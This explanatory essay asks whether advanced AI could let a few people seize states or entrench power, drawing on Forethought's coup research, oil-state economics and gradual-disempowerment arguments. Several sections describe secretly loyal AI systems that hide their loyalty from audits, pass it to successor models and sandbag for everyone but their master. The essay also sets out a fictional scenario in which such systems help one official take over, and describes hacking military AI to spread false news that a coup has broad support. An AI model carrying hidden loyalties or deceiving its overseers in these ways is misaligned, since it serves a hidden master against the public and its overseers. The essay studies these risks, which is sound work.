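# Could advanced AI enable coups or a permanent concentration of power?

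## Why has taking and keeping power always needed other people's help?

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power in which artificial intelligence does work that the plotters would otherwise need people to do. It is the most acute form of a broader worry that advanced AI could let a handful of people rule without the soldiers, officials and workers every government has depended on so far, and that nobody could then remove them. Few researchers worked on the subject full-time before Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Critics doubt that machines could replace subordinates so completely, or that institutions would fail so fast. The argument and many of the replies depend on the fact that people have always needed others' help to take or run a country.

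### Coups, backsliding and extreme power concentration

In a coup, a small group illegally seizes state power by force or the threat of it. In the familiar military version, senior officers send troops to occupy important buildings and intimidate likely opponents, then announce that they have won.

Backsliding is slower and works from inside the political system. A leader who already holds office, often with strong popular support, removes the checks on that office one by one by filling the courts with loyalists, putting pressure on the press and changing the electoral rules. At the extreme, this ends in an executive coup, or self-coup, though it can be hard to say exactly when it happened. On episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson gave Venezuela as the best example of the whole process, since it was a fairly healthy democracy for decades and most observers called it authoritarian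 by 2020.

Neither event is unusual. In an April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Davidson said there were about 400 attempted coups in the second half of the twentieth century, and more than 200 succeeded. Hardly any took place in mature democracies. Backsliding has happened in countries closer to being mature democracies, which is one reason Davidson thinks it is the more likely route in mature ones.

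Extreme power concentration means that a very small group holds unchecked power over everyone else. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, 2026) sets three conditions for it. First, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire great economic, political or military power, or great power over what people know and believe. Second, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment must become entrenched, meaning that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

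Entrenchment is the hardest condition to meet. A junta that takes the capital, rules badly for a few years and then gives way has acquired power and disempowered people, but it has not entrenched its power. The definition also covers cases without a coup, such as a company that comes to dominate an economy lawfully and then cannot be dislodged. Stead and Hobbs list four obstacles that have usually prevented entrenchment. Heads of state needed a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. Ordinary people could withhold their labour, military service and cooperation. Rival countries applied pressure, and leaders died. The first two obstacles exist only because rulers need help.

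### Why soldiers back the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh concludes that a military coup is best understood as a coordination game, rather than a contest that the side with more troops should win. In a coordination game, each player's best move depends on what the others are going to do. Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Few soldiers want to fight their own comrades. They also cannot easily tell whether a coup is succeeding, and The Strategy Bridge's review of the book calls it "supremely dangerous to choose the wrong side". So each soldier tries to guess which side the rest will back, and backs it too.

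A small example shows how much follows from this. Suppose an army has ten units, and each will join a coup only if it expects at least five *other* units to join. If every unit expects the rest to stay in barracks, each counts zero others, which is short of five, so all ten stay put and the expectation proves correct. If every unit expects the rest to join, each counts nine others, so all ten join, and that expectation proves correct as well. Both outcomes are stable, in the sense that no unit gains by switching on its own. Nothing in between is stable:

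| Units in the coup | What a unit inside does | What a unit outside does | Where it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (none inside) | counts 0 others, stays out | stays at 0 |
| 3 | counts 2 others, drops out | counts 3 others, stays out | falls to 0 |
| 5 | counts 4 others, drops out | counts 5 others, joins | cannot settle at 5 |
| 7 | counts 6 others, stays in | counts 7 others, joins | rises to 10 |
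| 10 | counts 9 others, stays in | (none outside) | stays at 10 |

More generally, if *k* units are in, each of them counts *k* − 1 others and stays only if *k* is at least 6. Each unit outside counts *k* and stays out only if *k* is at most 4. No value of *k* meets both conditions, so the army ends up entirely on one side.

Under this rule, the units' own preferences don't matter. Nine of the ten commanders may detest the plotters, and the coup can still succeed if each believes that the others are going along. Suppose three units seize the defence ministry and the radio transmitter and announce that the senior generals support them. The other seven cannot safely ask one another whether they would resist. If the broadcast convinces each of them that at least five units have joined, all seven join too, and the false claim of support becomes true.

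On AXRP, Davidson used Singh's theory to explain several habits of coup-makers that otherwise look theatrical. They capture radio stations early and keep their announcements believable by claiming the backing of the top generals rather than the entire nation. Sometimes they call the senior officers to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait for objections. Some officers may have agreed and others may have been vague, but if nobody objects, each officer sees that the others haven't objected either.

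Singh found a strong correlation between a coup's success and the plotters' ability to project control and make victory look inevitable. This leaves some room for the reverse reading, that plotters look like winners because they already have wide support. Mitchell Sutton, an analyst who reviewed Singh's book for Australian Outlook, rated its data highly whether or not readers accept its game theory. The argument about AI depends only on a weaker claim, that a coup requires many people either to take part or to stand aside, and that the plotters must somehow get them to do so.

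Shared expectations also protect governments. American soldiers expect one another to refuse to join an unlawful seizure of power, and that expectation is about as firm as in any army. Davidson thinks a plotter there would struggle even to raise the idea.

If machines that obey one commander regardless of what anyone else does replace four of the ten units, the old equilibrium survives, because each human unit counts only four others in the coup and stays in barracks. If they replace five, every human unit counts at least five others in the coup, whatever the other human units decide, and so joins under the rule. The commander no longer has to persuade anybody. Real armies have no such exact threshold, and Davidson suggests that a far smaller share might be enough. If a tenth of the forces were secretly loyal to one person and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis, that tenth could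 seize power before anyone else acted.

### What rulers need from everyone else

Coup leaders who control the army still need everyone else to keep doing their jobs, and their soldiers belong to the society they are trying to rule. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders met such widespread dissatisfaction that they eventually handed power back to a more democratic government.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin summed up the general point with a cliché, "no person rules alone". Even Vladimir Putin cannot personally collect the taxes or hold the guns. Davidson agreed, and they spent much of the conversation working out what each group of helpers can refuse to do.

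Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and human armies are very reluctant to fire on their own civilians, so mass protest limits what people who have just staged a coup can do. Wiblin added that not knowing whether the troops would obey may be enough to make plotters cautious. Officials can deliberately delay carrying out orders. A leader who wants to dismantle a constitution has to work through people with some ethical standards, and so needs an ideology, or at least a pretext, that supporters will accept. Workers can strike, which leaves the country worth little to whoever has seized it.

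All this gives people bargaining power, meaning what they can obtain from rulers or employers who need their work, taxes or consent. Davidson argues that sufficiently capable AI removes that need. Machine soldiers built only to follow instructions would fire when ordered to, and machine officials would carry out policies without qualms. If robots and software could also run the economy, a general strike would do the ruler little harm, because machines could replace the strikers.

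Davidson also argues that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy emerge because a country then gained a great deal from "a well educated, free population", which made it richer and so stronger in war. Other countries copied this model or had it forced on them. AI would reverse the incentive, because a state could be competitive even if its citizens were neither educated nor free. Wiblin recalled first seeing a version of this argument in a 2014 blog post by the economics writer Noah Smith, who worried that leaders would stop needing people for their armies and later for their economies.

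This historical claim is the weaker part of the case. Davidson presents industrial competition as one of several big drivers of democracy, and his own remarks about China show that a government can need its people without giving them democracy. He says the Chinese Communist Party depends on soldiers, many of whom would balk at truly terrible orders, and on a workforce that it tries hard to keep content. Rulers seem to give some consideration to people they need, but whether those people also get rights depends on other things. What would happen to citizens' position if rulers stopped needing them is a separate and harder question.

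Davidson does not think a takeover is likely. Power is widely distributed today, and the people who hold it can see the danger coming. Nearly all of them would lose from a takeover, so they have a strong incentive to build AI in ways that keep power spread out. He declined to give a probability for a tiny group seizing control of the United States, but said he would not be confident in putting it below 1%.

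### How capable the AI would have to be

The argument is about systems much stronger than those of early 2025. Davidson means AI that beats the best humans at designing weapons, controlling military systems, persuasion, political strategy and hacking, with one organisation able to run hundreds of millions of copies. He also assumes robots that can replace soldiers in the field and, for the full argument, factory workers. The interview starts from the premise that engineers have largely solved misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend, since a would-be dictator needs machines that obey.

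Keeping power takes more support than seizing it. Some coups have needed only a few battalions, and Davidson guesses that perhaps 10,000 drones, combined with good political strategy, could seize the key targets in a capital. But if a plotter had automated only the army, Davidson expects there would be an uproar and the country would stop functioning. The new regime would then have to rely on machines that would fire on crowds or machines that could do the crowds' jobs.

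By December 2026, AI agents often completed programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. Robots were much less advanced. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that a fully automated drone army "sounds like science fiction today".

### What AI companies have said about concentrated power

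People building the technology raised the worry long before Forethought did. In September 2017, OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory with a few dozen employees, and its founders were negotiating over who would control a planned for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to their co-founders Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the proposed terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". OpenAI later defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sutskever and Brockman wrote that the company's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk already feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship, and they told him it was therefore a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator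 if you chose to".

One line in the email comes very close to Davidson's argument. Musk had apparently reassured the others that their ability to leave was their greatest power. Sutskever and Brockman disagreed. They thought the company would matter far more than any individual once it was really on track to AGI. In their view, a threat to leave would then carry little weight, so helpers would lose their leverage as the project succeeded.

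The email became public during a lawsuit, and OpenAI chose what else to publish with it in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). Musk's message from a week earlier sounds milder. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly, and that he wanted about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. Still, the founders were writing to each other in private, so the email is better evidence of what they feared than anything a company has since put on its website.

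Even so, there are many public statements. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described one possible future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field) and another in which power is decentralised among people. He wrote that OpenAI would resist the technology's potential "to consolidate power in the hands of the few".

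Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) warns in general terms that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether its institutions are mature enough to use it. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* is more specific about the mechanism. He writes that powerful AI in the wrong hands could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy" and gives the same reason as Davidson, that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained human soldiers would be more likely to object to. Executives have a commercial interest in describing their products as world-changing, so such warnings are weak evidence that the danger is real, though this one also covers the company Amodei runs. He cites the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as times when firms captured states or began to act like them, and worries that AI will soon be so capable that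 it "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

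## Could a few people use AI to seize a state?

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, names company executives, heads of government and senior military officers as the most likely plotters. Amodei also would not fully trust executives or heads of government with powerful AI. All three groups already have lawful authority over the systems they would misuse, so the early steps of a plot could look like ordinary management. A plotter might command AI systems that openly obey one person, hide a loyalty inside systems that other people use, or give a small circle exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else's.

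### Open and secret loyalty

An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or small group over the law or the institution it serves. Forethought's researchers don't expect this by default, because military and government systems would face scrutiny and pressure to follow the law. But even leaders who have never thought of a coup have everyday reasons to want obedient systems, and subordinates find it hard to refuse their leaders.

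It is also hard to specify what a military system should do instead. Commanders are supposed to give orders, and in a constitutional crisis several authorities may each claim to be acting legally. In one of Forethought's examples, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so in some situations the robots carry out an illegal order.

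In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson imagined an American president insisting that a robot army obey its commander-in-chief. He thought this would violate the principles of the constitution but was unsure whether it would be illegal, since nobody has legislated for such an army.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to advance one party's interests while appearing to serve others. It needs no political consent, so it suits a company executive better than a president. In April 2025, researchers at Forethought thought it would be hard to put one into a prominent AI system unnoticed, because this took a lot of technical work and the deception that developers could then train into a model was easy to discover. They expect both obstacles to shrink. More capable systems could hide their loyalties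 better, and once AI does the research, an executive would not need to tell any engineer. One compromised generation of systems could then pass the loyalty to the next, long before an army starts testing the systems it plans to buy. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) suggests, based on small test models, that secret loyalties are already hard to detect from outside.

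### Exclusive access

Loyal AI systems matter most once armies and ministries are using them. Exclusive access, in which a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else, could be dangerous earlier. Forethought's researchers expect access to narrow in two ways. First, the number of leading projects may fall because training costs rise, a government merges projects, or the first project to automate its own research gets far ahead of the rest. Second, managers within each project may restrict the most dangerous capabilities to a few staff for good safety reasons, while the chief executive demands an exemption. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If progress sped up enough, a lead of months could become an enormous gap in capability.

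On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. For a time, a few people therefore knew of flaws that were presumably still unknown to most operators of the affected systems.

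This fits Forethought's prediction that companies would hold back advanced hacking ability on safety grounds. But a plotter would need much more than this. Two competing companies made the discovery independently, and both reported it. Neither described an immediate threat to the public, and the newer US "post-quantum" encryption standards do not share the weaknesses. The case would be very different if a single company led the field and its chief executive preferred to keep the discovery secret.

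### Project Prometheus

Each of these advantages makes the others easier to get. An executive can order openly obedient research systems to build secret loyalties into their successors, without involving anyone else. A head of state with private use of the best AI can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and whether the systems already there would support a coup. A secretly loyal model can also deliberately underperform for everyone but its master, so that only its master has access to its full capabilities even when everyone has the same product.

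Forethought's researchers combine all of this in a short fictional scenario about a government project called Prometheus. The left column below follows their story, and the right column is an inference about who could still interrupt it.

| What happens | Who could still stop it |
| --- | --- |
| In 2030 the US government brings frontier AI development and computing power under one project and gives Dr Nathan Reeves very broad authority over it. | Congress, by refusing the money or dividing the authority; the president, by appointing several heads |
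| Reeves gradually replaces human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. | The researchers, while they still work there; any official who has to approve the change |
| Reeves fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. | Reeves himself; an outsider with access to the adviser's logs |
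| His AI workforce builds in the loyalty, and each generation passes it to the next. | Auditors, if they can inspect the training process with tools as good as the project's own |
| Security tests find nothing. The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that are all secretly loyal to Reeves. | Military buyers, by insisting on other suppliers or keeping human crews |
| The president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, and Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. | Human units, if enough of them remain |
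| Reeves declares himself head of state. | Officials and workers, if the country still cannot run without them |

The people at the top of the table have the most power to stop Reeves but little reason to, because he has done nothing wrong yet and at first may not intend to. By the time he has, the remaining humans must either detect a loyalty he designed to be hidden or fight. The story also depends on some luck, since no rival project comes close to Prometheus, every generation of AI copies the loyalty faithfully, and no president dismisses Reeves in the years before the robots are ready.

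The second row seems to need the closest watch, because that is when the people who could notice and object leave. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. People still led most of the work, which is far from the situation in Reeves's laboratory, but the speed of the rise is more worrying than the level. However, the share of work that AI leads is only a rough guide to the danger in the scenario, which depends on how many people can still see what the research systems are doing and would object.

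### Three other routes through the army

Reeves takes power through secret loyalties in military systems. Forethought's researchers describe three other military routes. The simplest is a flawed command structure, in which the robots openly give too much weight to one person's orders. Military AI in 2025 followed instructions and left questions of legality to its human operators. To prevent its use in a coup, a robot army would sometimes have to refuse an order that a general insists is lawful, and people may be reluctant to trust machines with that judgement. A general could also use AI to draft a legal justification that the robots would accept.

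Plotters could use hacking to seize control of military machines that weren't built to be loyal to them. In Forethought's scenario, a president with exclusive access to the best hacking AI disables part of an automated army and uses the rest to impose martial law. Breaking into so many systems at once would be more plausible if they shared software, because a few flaws could then give access to most of them. They might share software if AI from one project had designed most of them in a hurry.

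The last route is a rapid, secret build-up of force, and it is the only one that works even if the state's army still consists of people. In this scenario, a company automates its own workforce, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots manufacture a swarm of tiny drones to neutralise key officials. Building a private army used to take many workers a long time, and one of them would have talked, but here machines do the work. This route requires the biggest advances in technology, since robots in 2026 were far from able to run an industrial base. It also requires a government that lets one company build the factories before intervening.

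### Backsliding with AI's help

A leader who already holds office may be able to seize a state without robots. Governments leave many of their legal powers unused because they have too few staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent's taxes and permits while leaving allies alone. AI systems loyal to the leader could replace the staff of bodies that check the leader's power, such as electoral commissions. Exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in political strategy and law would also help.

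AI could also assist a traditional military coup. In another Forethought scenario, which requires far less automation than Prometheus, most of an army relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at the same moment that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. If soldiers back the side they expect to win, as Singh's theory holds, this message would serve the same purpose as a captured radio station. It would probably work better, because each officer would receive it from a system he already trusted.

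Systems already in use provide some evidence about backsliding, though not about the robot coup. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six of them, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a Chinese policing platform. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies alike, though in different combinations. They had expected the features to differ greatly between types of government. For example, officials pooled administrative data for police use, and users ignored rules meant to keep a human in charge. The cases show that a leader who wants to weaken democracy might inherit useful tools from predecessors who had no such aim. But there were only six, chosen partly because public documents existed, so they cannot show how common this is or that any of these systems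 weakened a democracy.

Surveys of whole countries have more worrying results but are harder to interpret. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, report that the average score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and they think AI was a big factor. The scores also cover internet shutdowns and censorship, so they don't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

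The mechanism is still plausible. The Washington think tank CNAS (2020) pointed out that surveillance software lets a regime watch its opponents with far fewer resources than the Stasi needed, and PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes how facial recognition and movement tracking have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. Yet Feldstein and Joshi also describe technology working against rulers. Protesters with smartphones forced leaders from office in Nepal and Bangladesh, and in Hungary the exposure of corruption and new channels outside state-controlled media helped to unseat a powerful incumbent. None of those rulers had much stronger AI than everybody else, so these cases do not show what would happen if a ruler had exclusive access to it.

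### The engineers a ruler would still need

Dictators have long had to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, because a general who can win a war can also lead a coup. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue in *Foreign Affairs* that AI eases this choice and then creates a new problem. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) explains that software can either monitor officials or replace them. China's Zero Trust system monitored them by comparing records from more than 150 government databases, and it flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

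Replacing people with AI has made less progress, though the ambitions are large. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. According to Gunitsky and Schneier, a ruler who succeeds in replacing people with machines comes to depend on the few engineers who build, maintain and retrain those machines. Their work is too technical for the ruler to judge. They decide which threats the software flags, and in a revolt they could side with the challenger and delay the alerts by a few hours.

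Russia's behaviour suggests that regimes know how much they need IT specialists. When these workers began to flee after February 2022, the Kremlin offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages. Rulers who rent AI from abroad also depend on foreign companies and governments. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut off both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

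Forethought's researchers would probably reply that AI could do the engineers' work too. Davidson said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast that a "phase shift" comes once machines can fully replace people in the government and the army. A leader still relies on the humans who work alongside the AI until that point, but needs nobody after it. On this view, Zero Trust failed because the state still needed the officials it was watching, and a ruler who could have replaced them with AI would not have had to give way.

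That reply assumes that AI replaces everyone, including the people who can repair or retrain it, and that the ruler can trust what the engineers leave behind. A ruler who cannot tell whether engineers are cheating can hardly tell whether they have built a secret loyalty into the systems that replace them. So Forethought's worry about secret loyalties is also a reason to doubt that a president or general could safely replace everyone with AI. An executive at an AI company is better placed to check the systems but starts without an army. Gunitsky limits his claim to the foreseeable future, and mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon be fully autonomous.

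### Errors and slow adoption

Even reliable engineers could not give a ruler software that identifies every opponent. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this problem the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging someone. Suppose a country of 10 million people contains 1,000 real plotters. A low threshold might catch 900 of them but wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, or almost 100,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would then be plotters. A stricter threshold might wrongly flag only about 1,000 people but miss half the plotters.

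Better software would reduce both errors, but Anastasopoulos and Lian think the dilemma would remain because real threats are rare, citizens change their behaviour and officials manipulate the figures. They say China swings between tightening and abrupt loosening as a result, and give the end of its "zero covid" policy in December 2022 as an example. That example is mostly about local officials enforcing lockdowns, so it is weak evidence about predictive AI. The dilemma seems real, but it applies mainly to a regime that fears a backlash. Someone who already commands an obedient robot army has less need to predict who will protest.

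The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a broader doubt in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a capability, building products that use it, and adopting those products, and argue that people and organisations limit the speed of adoption. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people's jobs to shift towards supervising AI. If armies follow this pattern, most of the military routes to a coup that Forethought describes will not be possible for a long time, and people will have many years to notice a bad command structure.

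Forethought's researchers reply that military competition will force armies to adopt AI quickly, especially if millions of AI researchers are producing new weapons. It is hard to say who is right about armies, since none has come close to replacing its soldiers. The slow-adoption argument is weaker inside an AI company, where the developer is also the user and has no outside customer to convince. At Anthropic, Claude's share of research leadership rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Prometheus also begins inside an AI company, though it still has to go through army procurement.

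### How likely is it?

The available forecasts are personal judgements about different events. Nathan Labenz, host of Cognitive Revolution, summarised Davidson's view as roughly a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% without AI. The estimate presumably concerns leading or stable states, because coups succeeded several times a year worldwide in the late twentieth century, too often for the 2% to cover every country.

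*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter, gives a higher estimate. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23% if superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve alignment in time, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. The unconditional probability this path contributes is 23% multiplied by the probability that both conditions hold. That is 11.5% if the conditions have a 50% chance of holding together, and 2.3% if they have a 10% chance.

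Torges reached the total by giving each route a range and adding up the midpoints. The ranges come from gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The route in which an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI has a range of 2–10%, so it contributes about 6 of the 23 percentage points. Routes involving a head of government make up most of the total. Those involving company leaders contribute only about 8 points, because Torges expects a government to notice when a company at home is growing dangerously strong, and to be able to step in. Nearly all the estimates also depend on an assumed chance of about 70% that some country gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Lowering that chance to 35% would cut most of the estimates in half.

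The 23% is therefore not a forecast of coups. It includes scenarios where an autocrat who already rules a state overtakes the democracies, but not ones where a general takes over a single country and stops there. Torges also leaves out scenarios in which power concentrates without anyone deliberately seizing it.

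## Could citizens lose power without a coup, and could the loss be permanent?

Torges leaves out scenarios in which nobody plots to take power. Elections could take place on schedule and every official could obey the law, while the government gradually stopped needing its citizens' work, taxes or military service. Two works from 2025 explain how this might happen. Both predict that most people would lose their bargaining power, but they differ on whether anyone would still be in charge.

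### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine base their argument on oil states. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A government that lives mainly on oil gains little by building schools, because an educated population adds almost nothing to its income. Drago and Laine argue that AI able to do most jobs would put every state in a similar position. Taxes would come mostly from AI companies and the firms that use AI, and money spent on educating or employing ordinary people would bring no return.

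An invented example shows how this weakens workers' bargaining power. Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from taxes on wages. A year-long strike by half the workers would cost it 40 units. If AI companies paid most of the tax and wages supplied only 20 units, the same strike would cost it 10. If the strikers wanted a pension costing 15 units a year, agreeing to it rather than enduring the strike would save the government 25 units in the first case but cost it an extra 5 in the second.

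The result depends on wages shrinking, not just on AI growing. If revenue from wages stayed at 80 units and AI companies paid another 320, wages would again supply a fifth of revenue. But the strike would still cost the government 40, so a government that cared only about money would still pay 15 to end it. It could survive the strike more easily, though, because it would lose a tenth of its income instead of two-fifths.

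Drago and Laine expect wages to collapse. They cite a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages plummet as the last human tasks are automated. In one variant, humans keep some tasks and wages later recover.

Oil states vary widely in how well they provide for their citizens. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy people off with welfare. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap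 armed drones would remove that threat, and that a ruler who has made concessions can withdraw them later.

Norway is a more hopeful case. Oil supplies about 30% of its state revenue, and the country has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. Before it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an active press. A study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not. It seems to matter that the institutions came first, which is encouraging for today's rich democracies because they too would have theirs in place before a windfall from AI.

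Drago and Laine think few countries are well enough governed to copy Norway. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the Norwegian state still depends on its citizens. Most of its revenue comes from outside the oil industry, and people staff its army, ministries and oil platforms. Norway's institutions have survived a large oil income, but no country's institutions have yet had to survive the state no longer needing its citizens' taxes or labor.

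Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, so incentives alone don't determine what a society does, but they expect incentives to prevail in the long run. For example, bronze was scarce and armed a small elite in chariots. Power spread more widely after iron, which was plentiful, made it possible to arm whole armies of infantry. That change took a very long time, so it gives little idea of how quickly a modern democracy would respond to AI.

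### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same loss of bargaining power but follows it further. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well mainly because they cannot run without people. Co-author David Duvenaud told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed".

People do most of the work in the economy and buy most of what it produces. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP. A café chain serves people because they have wages to spend, whether or not its owners care about them. If AI takes over the work, people lose their wages and companies start producing for whoever still has money, which might increasingly mean other companies' AI systems. People could live comfortably on dividends or welfare while having less and less say in what the economy produces. In a worse scenario,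 data centre operators outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities.

Ideas have also depended on people to spread them. A belief that ruins the community that holds it tends to disappear when that community loses out to others, which limits how harmful beliefs can become. AI systems that write, recommend and hold conversations could keep a harmful belief going without many human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

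Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that stops needing taxpayers and soldiers, much as Drago and Laine do, but they also discuss the law. Officials and judges now apply it with some discretion, and citizens can more or less understand it. If AI systems drafted and interpreted legislation, people might still vote, but for politicians who relied on AI to know what the law was.

Losses in one area then make losses in the others worse. A company that profits from replacing its staff with AI can spend the money lobbying against limits on doing so and persuading the public that the change is good. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to rely on the state for money while the state no longer needs their taxes.

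Citizens could lose power this way without anyone wanting it. A manager automates because a competitor has, and a defence minister because a rival country might. Someone in love with a chatbot argues that people should stop sneering at such relationships. Each has an understandable reason, and those who hold back fall behind.

In the intelligence curse, states, companies and owners of capital stay powerful and stop caring about everyone else. In gradual disempowerment, presidents and shareholders could eventually lose control as well, without any AI system planning to take it.

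In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson doubts that last step, pointing out that income would not disappear along with wages. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and AI can invest it for them. Governments could tax any money that AI systems did earn. Human owners would therefore still decide what to buy, including which films and news, though far fewer people would have much to spend.

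He also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete until they all lost control, when a truthful AI could warn them that this would happen. He guesses that a world in which developers solve misalignment and everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a misalignment catastrophe.

Kulveit replied that people can hold an office or nominally own an income without controlling it. British officials still collect customs duties in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend them. AI systems in a ministry might likewise serve the ministry instead of the minister. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that even very able researchers follow the economic argument but avoid its implications for states and culture.

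The example of English kings gives Kulveit's argument less support than it may seem to, because the kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over his powers and was executed. Today's rulers would presumably also resist if they saw machines taking over their authority, and they would have better advice than Charles had. But the dispute changes little for most citizens, because Davidson agrees that the process could leave power with a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials. He disagrees mainly about whether this group would lose power too.

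In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios of gradual power loss include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised opposition, which could also help ordinary people. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may mobilise long before AI can do those jobs. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion. That is a good reason to expect a conflict, but it doesn't show that the companies would win.

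### The companies on the other side of the bargain

A few companies may end up with much of the bargaining power that workers lose. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines why the market for AI models might become a monopoly. Training a leading model is very expensive, but running it is relatively cheap, so the company with the most customers can have the lowest cost per customer. Its users also supply data that improve the next model. If its AI speeds up the company's research, competitors may be unable to catch up.

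The AI market was still competitive in October 2024, when 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4 and prices were close to running costs. But in INET's *Neural Network Effects*, Korinek warns that a concentrated market could bring "unprecedented accumulations of economic and political power". One way companies can turn economic power into political power is by influencing their regulators. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science preprint, links the concentration of capital in AI to a stronger interest in regulatory capture, presumably because companies that have invested heavily in chips and buildings have more to lose from unfavorable rules.

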